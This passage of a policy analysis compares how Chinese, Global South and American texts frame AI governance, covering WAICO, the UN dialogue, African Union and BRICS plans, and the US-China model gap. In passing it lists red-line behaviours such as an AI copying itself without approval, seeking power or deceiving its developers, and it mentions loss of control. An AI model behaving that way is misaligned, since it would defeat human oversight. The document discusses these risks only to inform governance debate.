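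The concrete help so far comes from Xi's speech rather than the agreement, and is modest. If about 130 developing countries split the 5,000 training places equally over the five years, each could send about eight people a year. The cooperation centres and weather-warning system might reach more people, though China would run them mainly with regional groupings and individual governments.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with Beijing's insistence on the UN. The Initiative supported an institution created through discussions at the UN, and the Action Plan called the UN the "main channel", but WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) noted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nonetheless attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*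 (2026). Ten days earlier, in Geneva, he had promoted a UN fund to pay for much the same things: skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund and WAICO could complement each other or compete for the same governments' attention. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree positions with its members before they go to the UN. That would make the UN more important to Beijing and help it get what it wants there.

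### Proposals by Chinese scholars and institutes

Chinese scholars have been more direct about extreme risks. In July 2023 Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. Xi's Initiative, issued three months later, mentioned "unpredictable risks" but not extinction.

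The most specific proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Zeng, Bengio and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, signed a statement on "red lines" that no AI should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving its developers. At later meetings, the group asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, developers to demonstrate that their models would not cross the lines, and scientists to find ways for countries to verify this.

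Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, works on what companies should do. In July 2025, it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with two sets of thresholds. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning, while a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. The framework resembles the safety policies that American companies have written for themselves, and its usefulness likewise depends on whether developers follow it.

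None of these proposals is a complete plan for superintelligence. The red lines come closest, because they list things that nobody should build and include a call for verification. But the scientists do not say which countries would sign first, what would happen to a government that refused, or when, if ever, people could safely go further. MIRI's draft treaty and *AI 2040* answer all three questions, however optimistically, and there is no published Chinese equivalent.

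The red-line statement is weak evidence about Chinese opinion, since Western scientists helped write it and the organisers presumably invited people who were already worried. But it shows that well-connected Chinese scholars can agree with Bengio on what to forbid. Xue is unlikely to be a dissident, since he chairs the government-appointed committee that drew up China's principles for AI governance in 2019.

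In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society), Alvin Graylin describes a session at the 2026 Shanghai conference on how countries might cooperate on AGI without adopting the same laws. The countries would agree on a vocabulary for AI accidents, a format for reporting them and a set of tests that each side accepted. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, by which the American and Soviet navies reduced the danger of collisions while remaining enemies. Several of Graylin's contacts also backed, unprompted, an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These proposals are modest compared with a treaty, but they go further on safety than the WAICO agreement.

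### What authors in China can say in public

The Initiative and the Action Plan have no named authors, so they show the government's position but not the views of the officials who drafted them. Signed texts do not always reveal more. In *A new paradigm* (2025), an opinion piece for the state newspaper China Daily, Liu Dian praised the Action Plan as a forward-looking framework two weeks after its publication. State television's coverage of Xi's 2026 speech featured Yao Xu, secretary-general of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai (CCTV News, *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity*, 2026). The centre's journal lists "the integration of global vision with Chinese subjectivity" as the first of its orientations (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026).

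Liu and Yao may believe everything they wrote, but a reader could not tell if they didn't. A Chinese scholar who thought that Beijing should cap its own laboratories before Washington did, or that WAICO was a waste of money, would struggle to publish this in China and might damage their career by trying. So the absence of such articles is weak evidence about how many people hold these opinions. American authors also adapt to their audience, as Anthropic did when it flattered the Trump administration. But other Americans can publish plans that contradict both the company and the government, and several have.

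Chinese sources sometimes present criticism as someone else's opinion. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy with Yao as a guest, lists in its outline a segment on whether WAICO is a geopolitical instrument or a public good, under the heading of American perceptions. People are more critical in private. Graylin's contacts told him that developers already found the government's rules burdensome, and that officials understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. Hardly anyone would put this in an official text. However, the contacts are anonymous, and people who talk to visiting Americans may have messages to pass on.

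Public statements probably reveal most about a speaker's own views when they go beyond the official line at the time, as Zeng's did in 2023. The official line has since changed. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, identifies Xi's 2026 speech as his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. One leading safety researcher joked in Shanghai that he could have written Xi's remarks on safety himself. Scholars can presumably now use the phrase "loss of control" more freely, but it will also be harder to tell whether they believe it or are repeating Xi.

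### The dispute over sincerity

Critics of the Chinese proposals mostly accept that developing countries would benefit, but object to what China would gain. Basu argues that training courses and exports of AI increase China's material power, while its diplomacy at the UN makes state control of technology look legitimate. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 adds, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), that WAICO need not replace other institutions to matter. Officials will attend its courses and apply its standards, and over time they may come to regard Chinese practice as normal. Chinese models that avoid the subject of protest in China may also do so when used abroad, in Kenya for example.

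Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS, is less alarmed. In the same collection, she says WAICO mostly brings together things China already does with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms, if they spread at all, to spread more through cheap models than through WAICO's documents.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that if other countries adopt Chinese rules, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. This commercial objection may well be correct, and it gives American companies a reason to worry, but it does not show that the rules would be bad for anyone else.

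The most serious criticism is that Beijing asks other governments to lift restrictions and share technology but asks nothing comparable of Chinese laboratories. The promise of human control is also ambiguous. Arcesati points out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. These bodies might prevent a disaster, since the Party fears losing power and so has good reason to guard against an AI that could take it, but other countries would have no way to check.

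The Chinese reply is that American talk of safety is itself a pretext. In his speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but the reference was clear. Graylin's contacts made a more practical argument that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories short of it are more likely to skimp on testing.

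The accusation has some force, since Anthropic and IFP both want safety talks alongside tighter chip controls. The claim about computing power is less convincing. Tests need chips, but Graylin also found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a rule to comply with rather than a subject for research, so they would probably use most of any extra chips to train and run models. The reply also doesn't address the omission, because a Chinese laboratory that lost control of a system would cause the same damage whatever the motives behind American export controls.

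In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, although heads of laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing them. Such limits can have good safety reasons, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But Beijing would then be withholding a technology from other countries on security grounds, which is what it accuses Washington of doing. Its decision may be a better test of its sincerity about equal rights than its conduct so far, which has required little sacrifice. China has gained customers and goodwill from open models and lost nothing by condemning controls on chips it wants to buy.

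Davutoğlu concludes in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* that the US and Chinese governments both want control, legitimacy and influence, but pursue them differently. That seems fair, and it makes asking whether China is sincere less useful than it first appears. Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but still favours engagement, arguing that a shared set of tests would be better than none, whatever China's reason for signing up.

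### Frames of the Chinese texts

| Text | Main requests concerning other countries | Dominant frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks to the Security Council (July 2023), Zeng | Consider a UN working group on AI | Shared-problem | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023), Chinese government | Respect equal rights to AI, end technological blocs, discuss a UN institution | Access | Shared-problem |
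| Red-line statement (March 2024), Chinese and Western scientists | Forbid five dangerous kinds of AI behaviour everywhere | Shared-problem | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025), Chinese government | Share infrastructure, data and open-source AI; recognise each other's safety tests | Access | Shared-problem |
| Risk framework (July 2025), Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | None directly; developers should respect common danger thresholds | Shared-problem | None |
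| WAICO agreement (July 2026), 29 governments | Match suppliers with users, train people, align standards | Access | Shared-problem |
| Speech in Shanghai (July 2026), Xi | Join in training and cooperation centres, oppose security barriers | Access | Shared-problem |

WAICO is the entry whose classification is most open to dispute. Like the White House's race plan, it promotes AI exports to friendly countries. But the White House names dominance as its goal, while the WAICO agreement is about wider access, and most of its functions serve that. A reader who agreed with Caster about Beijing's intentions would classify WAICO as a race plan too.

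All four official texts use the same pair of frames, whereas the American plans for a lead varied in theirs. But the Chinese government wrote two of the four texts, its president delivered the third, and it proposed the organisation behind the fourth, so they are closer to one observation than to four and are weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese view of AI. Zeng, Xue and Concordia AI are also Chinese, but their proposals have more in common with those of Bengio in Montreal and MIRI in California than with their own government's.

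## Global South proposals for access and development

China says its proposals serve developing countries, and many of those countries do ask for what it offers, for their own reasons. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing countries, briefly explains these reasons in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Most of these countries cannot yet build or govern AI. The Centre fears that they will come to depend on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on those countries' own data. This resembles a familiar complaint about the trade in cocoa and copper, in which poor countries export the raw material and buy back the finished product.

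The United States has about 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, citing the UN's scientific panel on AI. That leaves about 10% for everyone else, including Europe and Japan. To remedy this, developing countries propose shared computing power, technology transfer, open models and a real vote on the rules.

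### What the African Union wants to build

The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024, a year before China proposed WAICO. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but only 1.8% of the world's large data centres, which meet roughly a tenth of African demand. Power cuts are common in most of the continent. Developers building speech recognition for an African language often lack the data to train it. The Union also worries that models trained mainly in English will spread the worldview of rich countries along with their language.

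Most of the strategy's requests are to Africans. The AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, should write a five-year implementation plan, organise African research on the risks and lead Africa's part in international talks. Governments should write national strategies and give AI specialists reasons to stay, and companies should invest. The last requests are to foreign donors, who should help provide data, computing power and training.

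The African Union wants African governments and companies to provide most of the money for AI, so that Africans control what they build, but it concedes that African companies currently invest very little. It therefore proposes a regional fund that would combine development aid with private and philanthropic money, and two conferences on how to finance AI. It does not say how much any of this would cost.

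The expected gains are not much more certain. According to the strategy, generative AI could add $110 billion to $220 billion a year to African economies if Africa captured 5% of McKinsey's estimate of the worldwide gains. The strategy gives no basis for the 5% figure and acknowledges that there is little evidence so far of AI's effects on African economies.

The Union's most far-reaching proposal is for a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan to build large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. Frontier models already have such effects, so the proposal, read literally, would require OpenAI and DeepSeek to apply. Neither seems likely to do so, and the Union does not explain how it would make them.

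### Two declarations without a budget

A year after the African strategy, the leaders of BRICS met in Rio de Janeiro and issued a statement on governing AI. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The host, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI "must not be a privilege for the few", as D'Auria reported for the Brazilian presidency of BRICS in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

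In the statement, BRICS leaders say that every country, whatever its stage of development, has a right to develop and use AI. They ask for easier access to the technology and its "critical components", which presumably include advanced chips, and for fewer obstacles to financing research. They also want open-source models, and technical standards that do not shut smaller companies and poorer countries out of the market. They address most of these requests to the world in general, with the UN at the centre. They name only the multilateral development banks as a source of money, and they create no fund.

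The consultancy Trivium China pointed out in *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) that the BRICS leaders' statement closely follows Beijing's 2023 Initiative. The resemblance is plain in the passages on equal rights and sovereignty. But the leaders also ask for fair payment when AI companies use copyrighted work, and for protection of workers' jobs and dignity, which the Initiative does not mention. China clearly influenced the statement but was not its only author.

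India hosted the next large meeting, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has sections on skills, science, energy, security, growth and access. Its main tool for access is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to help countries obtain basic AI resources and support local innovation. The declaration also includes shared collections of successful AI applications and of security tools, and a network of scientific institutions. All are voluntary, and the declaration provides no money for them.

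The ministry lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. The countries include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. A text that all of them endorse is unlikely to require much of any country. African support was limited, with only 12 African Union members on the list and neither South Africa nor Nigeria among them.

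Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes hopes among some participants that middle powers would find a way to stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits of AI. But the summit week produced a great deal of investment and few binding commitments. That may have been a good result for India, which wants data centres and customers for its technology companies, but it was a weaker one for countries where nobody plans to invest.

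### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

Developing countries have more influence at the UN, where they form a majority of the General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026), the Dialogue's mandate, set before governments first met, is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides.

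The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, promoted it as a correction to a system in which the countries most exposed to AI had the least say over its rules. Every government would have an equal seat. Attending costs money, however. The African Union had complained that most such meetings take place in expensive cities in rich countries, and in April the G77, the UN's main group of developing countries, asked for help with travel. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026).

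The panel has 40 members from every region of the world. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its preliminary report covers the concentration of computing power and the speed of progress. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling these agents lag behind. The panel warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought advice would politicise the science.

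This left governments free to choose the findings they wanted. Uruguay spoke for the developing countries in Geneva, and the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomes the report as scientific confirmation of what those countries had been saying about concentration and inequality. The group declared that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue", and its statement omits the report's finding about control.

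The group's requests were more practical than those of BRICS. It asked the UN to help build universities, research centres and regulators instead of running isolated training courses, and to include technology transfer. It also asked the UN to implement the Secretary-General's existing options for voluntary financing, a modest request that rich countries can agree to without paying anything. Finally, it asked that the Dialogue match countries with partners and that UN bodies coordinate their work.

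Civil society groups asked for much more. Two networks of campaigners from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement before the meeting, according to Third World Network. CADE reports that they also want a "CERN for AI", but theirs would be a public computing facility with research centres in many places, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries. The proposed European laboratory of the same name would offer most developing countries partial membership at best.

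The Dialogue cannot compel the United States or China to act, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out, but it can help other countries pool resources and recognise one another's rules. Costa Rica proposed that governments agree by 2027 on at least common terms, risk categories and accident-reporting formats. Some pooling of computers and researchers has already begun on a small scale without the UN. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies.

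The UN process may not last. The Assembly has so far scheduled only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### India, the Gulf and governments that join both sides

The joint statements make the Global South look more united than it is. India belongs to BRICS and the G77, but the African Union's strategy lists it with the United States, China, the EU and Britain among the places that dominate AI development. The Indian government is paying domestic companies, such as the start-up Sarvam, to train models. India stayed out of WAICO and joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains. It has reason to support open access to chips and foreign models while it catches up, but less reason to share its own models with competitors if it succeeds.

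The richest Gulf states take a simpler approach and buy access from the Americans. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are both in Pax Silica. At its June 2026 summit, the Emirates also signed a joint statement on the opportunities of AI. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* presents the statement as support for secure supply chains and a "trusted and inclusive" AI ecosystem. This access comes with supervision. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has offered a system that would continuously show where its American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). This is a reasonable trade for the Emirates, though an African government that puts sovereignty first might find it humiliating.

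The Emirates also belong to BRICS, so they and India have both endorsed a statement against barriers to supply chains and joined a coalition that aims to reduce dependence on China.

Kazakhstan went further and joined both powers' organisations within three weeks. Its deputy prime minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). On 16 July it was a founding member of WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither agreement prevents a country from joining both, and one that wants buyers for its minerals and customers for its data centres has little to gain from choosing between them.

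Latin American governments have split between Pax Silica and WAICO. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica at the June summit, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela were among WAICO's founders. The split matches each government's existing relations with Washington fairly well, though Brazil's are more complicated. It doesn't match their needs, since Chile and Brazil lack much the same things.

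Most governments are choosing between products more than between alliances. Chatham House describes the choice as one between American systems that the supplier controls and Chinese models that anyone can download. In June, Washington's order to switch off Anthropic's best model for foreigners made the Chinese models look safer. But downloaded models still need chips to run on, and the best chips are American.

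### Whether silence on superintelligence is a blind spot

These documents say little about AI that surpasses people. The New Delhi declaration and the G77's Geneva statement do not mention it. The African Union asks its Commission to lead Africa's part in debates about "existential risks" and calls for African research on long-term dangers, but plans nothing else on the subject.

The BRICS leaders devote a paragraph to artificial general intelligence, more than Koundouri and colleagues found in the national documents they read. They ask that research on it be ethical and responsible and that it help emerging economies grow. They warn that control by a few actors would increase inequality and create new kinds of dependence, but they do not consider the possibility that nobody would control it.

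This can be called a blind spot even if extinction is unlikely. The African Union plans to start its core projects in 2028, after a review in 2027. If powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei thinks possible, African governments will be training people for jobs that AI can do by the time the courses end. A country that wins fair access to today's models also has no claim on the systems that replace them. Whoever controls a superintelligence could ignore every declaration signed in Rio or New Delhi, and a data centre in Nairobi would not protect Kenyans from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

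Some people in developing countries make this shared-problem argument themselves. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal researcher, founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, where Africans work on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu and several co-authors argue that these countries have a stake in the most advanced systems even though they are not building them. Kenya's government belongs to the G77 and WAICO.

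The reply is that other plans had already left these countries out. *AI 2040* and MIRI's treaty both start from a deal between the United States and China, and none of the founders of MacAskill's project is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Zambia has no laboratory of its own to slow down, and it has not been offered a vote on whether others should slow theirs. But its diplomats can get training places and perhaps a data centre. On this view, asking for those things is a sensible use of limited influence, and it is somewhat hypocritical for the countries building superintelligence to lecture others about it.

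This explains the silence well but does less to justify it. Being excluded from decisions about superintelligence is a problem of access, possibly the most serious one. A government that demands a vote on technical standards could also demand one on whether companies may build superintelligent systems at all. The G77 came close when it warned that AI governance would fail if only the countries with the greatest technological capabilities shaped it, but it did not apply that warning to superintelligence.

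A slowdown would not necessarily hurt countries trying to catch up. MIRI's halt would keep the AI frontier from moving further ahead of them, and the published research in *AI 2040* would help them reach it. Developing countries could offer to support such a plan in return for computing power and a share of the benefits, roughly the exchange Bengio has suggested. The inspections would be harder to accept, because MIRI's rules would put any large new African data centre under foreign monitoring.

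When developing countries set the agenda themselves, they chose subjects other than catastrophic risk, though probably not because they were unaware of it. India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit, where Britain, the host, had put the concern on the agenda. The declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models.

People's priorities may depend on whether they hold office as well as on whether they come from a poor country. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. These rankings do not separate rich governments from poor ones, and the other groups may have included many organisations from rich countries. But they fit the contrast between Abungu and the diplomats,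 whose job is to secure benefits for their countries.

### Frames of the Global South texts

| Text | Main requests concerning other countries | Dominant frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental strategy (July 2024), African Union | Help to fund data, computing power and skills; give Africa a larger part in global rules | Access | Shared-problem |
| Statement on AI (July 2025), BRICS leaders | Open up technology and components, work through the UN, keep AI under human oversight | Access | Shared-problem |
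| New Delhi declaration (February 2026), 90 countries and two organisations | Share AI resources and successful uses voluntarily | Access | None |
| Joint statement (2026), Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | Build a public computing facility open to developing countries | Access | None |
| Geneva statement (July 2026), G77 and China | Transfer technology, finance capacity-building, strengthen the UN's role | Access | None |

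The table omits the UN panel's report because the report makes no recommendations. The New Delhi declaration is the most doubtful entry because its endorsers ask for so little. It fits the access frame because it describes success as AI whose benefits everyone shares, but the American government could endorse it without giving up the AI race.

All five texts have the same dominant frame, so they agree more than the American, European or Chinese texts did, but they are not independent of one another. China belongs to BRICS, joins the G77's statements and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and many of the same foreign ministries worked on all three. The African Union's strategy is better evidence that the frame does not come only from China, because China is not a member and the strategy describes the shortages in the most detail. Four of the five texts are official, and the fifth comes from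 networks that campaign on digital justice, so the table probably understates how much people in these countries disagree.

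## Whether China is racing and whether a lead would be decisive

Which of these plans seems sensible depends heavily on whether China is racing to build superintelligence and whether a lead of a year or two would be decisive. If China is racing, an American offer to slow down might let it win; otherwise, American companies are mostly racing one another. If a short lead would make little difference, it is not worth sacrificing much for. People of any nationality could answer either question either way, so differences in framing that look national may come from disagreements about the facts.

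### What Beijing and Chinese companies want

China's government has officially aimed to lead the world in AI since 2017. Its New Generation AI Development Plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, as JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) recounts. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Just Security.

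A country can lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case that the Chinese government wants to do both. In 2020, the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute tasked with building agents that have the core mental abilities of a human. In 2023, the city promised to explore new routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

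Part of this case depends on a translation. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include any chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo first used the term in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Party's newspaper soon explained it as the opposite of specialised AI. The Jamestown Foundation also counts as evidence a ministry's instruction to plan for "general large models" in manufacturing, which sounds more like a plan to improve factories than to build superintelligence.

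The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 has the same emphasis. It aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer products and public services, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Jamestown Foundation replies that Beijing sees wide use and frontier research as supporting each other. Beijing probably does, but a government can hold that view without expecting machines to surpass people soon.

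*An anon asks the question*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, is a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, which the sceptic wins. One of the sceptic's best examples is a funding round in which the industry ministry named AGI as a priority. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000, and the ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse. Regulators had also made Baidu wait months for a licence before the public could use its chatbot, which a government in a hurry would be unlikely to do.

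Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, came to a similar view in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close. They thought the race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

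Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's reasons are commercial. Wages make up about half of the world's output, so a company whose AI could do most human work would be selling into the world's largest market. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

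China's spending on AI is harder to interpret. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year, spread over everything from chips to robotics and new materials. Stargate, a single American data-centre venture, intended to spend $100 billion a year. Some of ChinaTalk's other comparisons are now out of date. In early 2025 it reported that none of the main Chinese start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. By July 2026 one of them, Zhipu, had listed its shares under the name Z.ai and was worth $65 billion, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre.

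China's shortage of chips, which people often cite as evidence that it isn't racing, reflects its ability more than its intentions. A country that cannot get enough good chips would have no giant training clusters however much it wanted them. ChinaTalk's sceptic made a better argument about intentions by pointing out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several giant clusters, and left them scattered across small data centres that often stood half idle.

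Open release is also evidence against the idea that China is racing, since a government that expected superintelligence to bring dominance would be foolish to let its companies give their best models away. But a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to release its models openly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), written for Congress, treats openness as a way for China to strengthen its industrial dominance. The magazine American Affairs warns Americans not to assume that China has settled for second place, since it may sincerely measure success by different standards.

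On balance, several Chinese companies are racing towards AGI with too few chips, while their government is instead trying to make China the biggest user of AI. That could change quickly. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Beijing's policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong its leaders thought China's technology and economy were. Most of the sceptics' evidence also predates Claude Mythos Preview, which some people in China called a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning that it shocked China as DeepSeek had shocked the United States.

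American authors who want a lead may need to show only that a Chinese company could build superintelligence and that the Party could then take control of it. Beijing's priorities matter more to those who want a slowdown, because a government that cares mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals would give up less by agreeing to limits on frontier AI.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Some estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models give the time since an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. Others give the difference in test scores as a percentage, which is a poor guide to how long China would need to catch up because the difference shrinks when both sides approach full marks.

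The research group Epoch AI and CAISI both measure the US-China AI gap in months, Epoch AI with an index that combines many tests and CAISI with its own set of tests. Bloomberg Intelligence uses percentages, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The latest warning is Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other things.

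The argument was fiercest in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding. Zvi Mowshowitz thought in *On Kimi K3* that it was several months behind overall. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the leading models at cyberattacks.

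| Date | What was compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| From January 2026 | Best closed models and best open-weight models, from any country | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | The frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | American and Chinese models' performance | 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence |
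| July 2026 | Best closed models and Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |
| October 2026 | Top American and Chinese models' performance | About 3% | China Daily |
| November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Could reach 9 months | Ahmed |

Estimates of the gap vary partly with the method of calculation, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose that the best American models score 70 in May and 80 in September, and that a Chinese model scores 74 in October. The Chinese model is five months behind if measured from the May model and one month behind if measured from the September model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of a little over three months. Kimi K3 also fell between two American models, outperforming Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5, which had come out only in June.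 So the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* could put the gap at a couple of weeks, while Mowshowitz put it at about six months.

The best single estimate of the US lead over China in AI is probably six months for the second half of 2026, though anything from four to nine months is defensible. That is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

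### How fast a lead turns into national power

About two weeks after Anthropic's essay appeared, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University disputed seven of its assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI.

Ding first objects that the predicted date keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now says 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that time that AGI is two years away. This is his weakest objection, because a forecast can slip by a year and still be roughly right, and AI already writes most of the code at the companies making the forecast.

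Ding's objection about the speed of adoption, from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is much stronger. Technologies with uses almost everywhere, such as electricity, add to a country's power by spreading through its whole economy, so the country that adopts them most widely gains the most, even if it didn't invent them. Ding studied more than ten such technologies and found that this process was slow for all of them. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through new weapons.

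Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years", citing the speed of weapons development in the war in Ukraine. Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. He also points to an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising the AI. An army or a national economy would have to redesign the jobs of millions of people in the same way.

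The best reply is that some uses of AI need very few adopters. Firefox's developers, for example, could use Mythos to help fix bugs without first rebuilding anything like a factory. AI that does AI research is the extreme case, because the company that builds it is also its first user. A reader commenting on Ding's article fairly complained that he says too little about the possibility of AI improving itself, which he covers in one paragraph. CNAS (2026) says that self-improving AI is close, and that MiniMax, a Chinese company, already credits one of its models with helping in its own training.

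Automated research would not necessarily make a lead longer. Suppose an American company is 12 months ahead when AI doubles the speed of its research. By the time a Chinese company reaches the same point a year later, the American company has made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. But the Chinese company's research then speeds up too, so it covers the same ground in a year and is still 12 months behind. The gap in ability has doubled, but the gap in time hasn't changed. Mowshowitz made a similar point in July, writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

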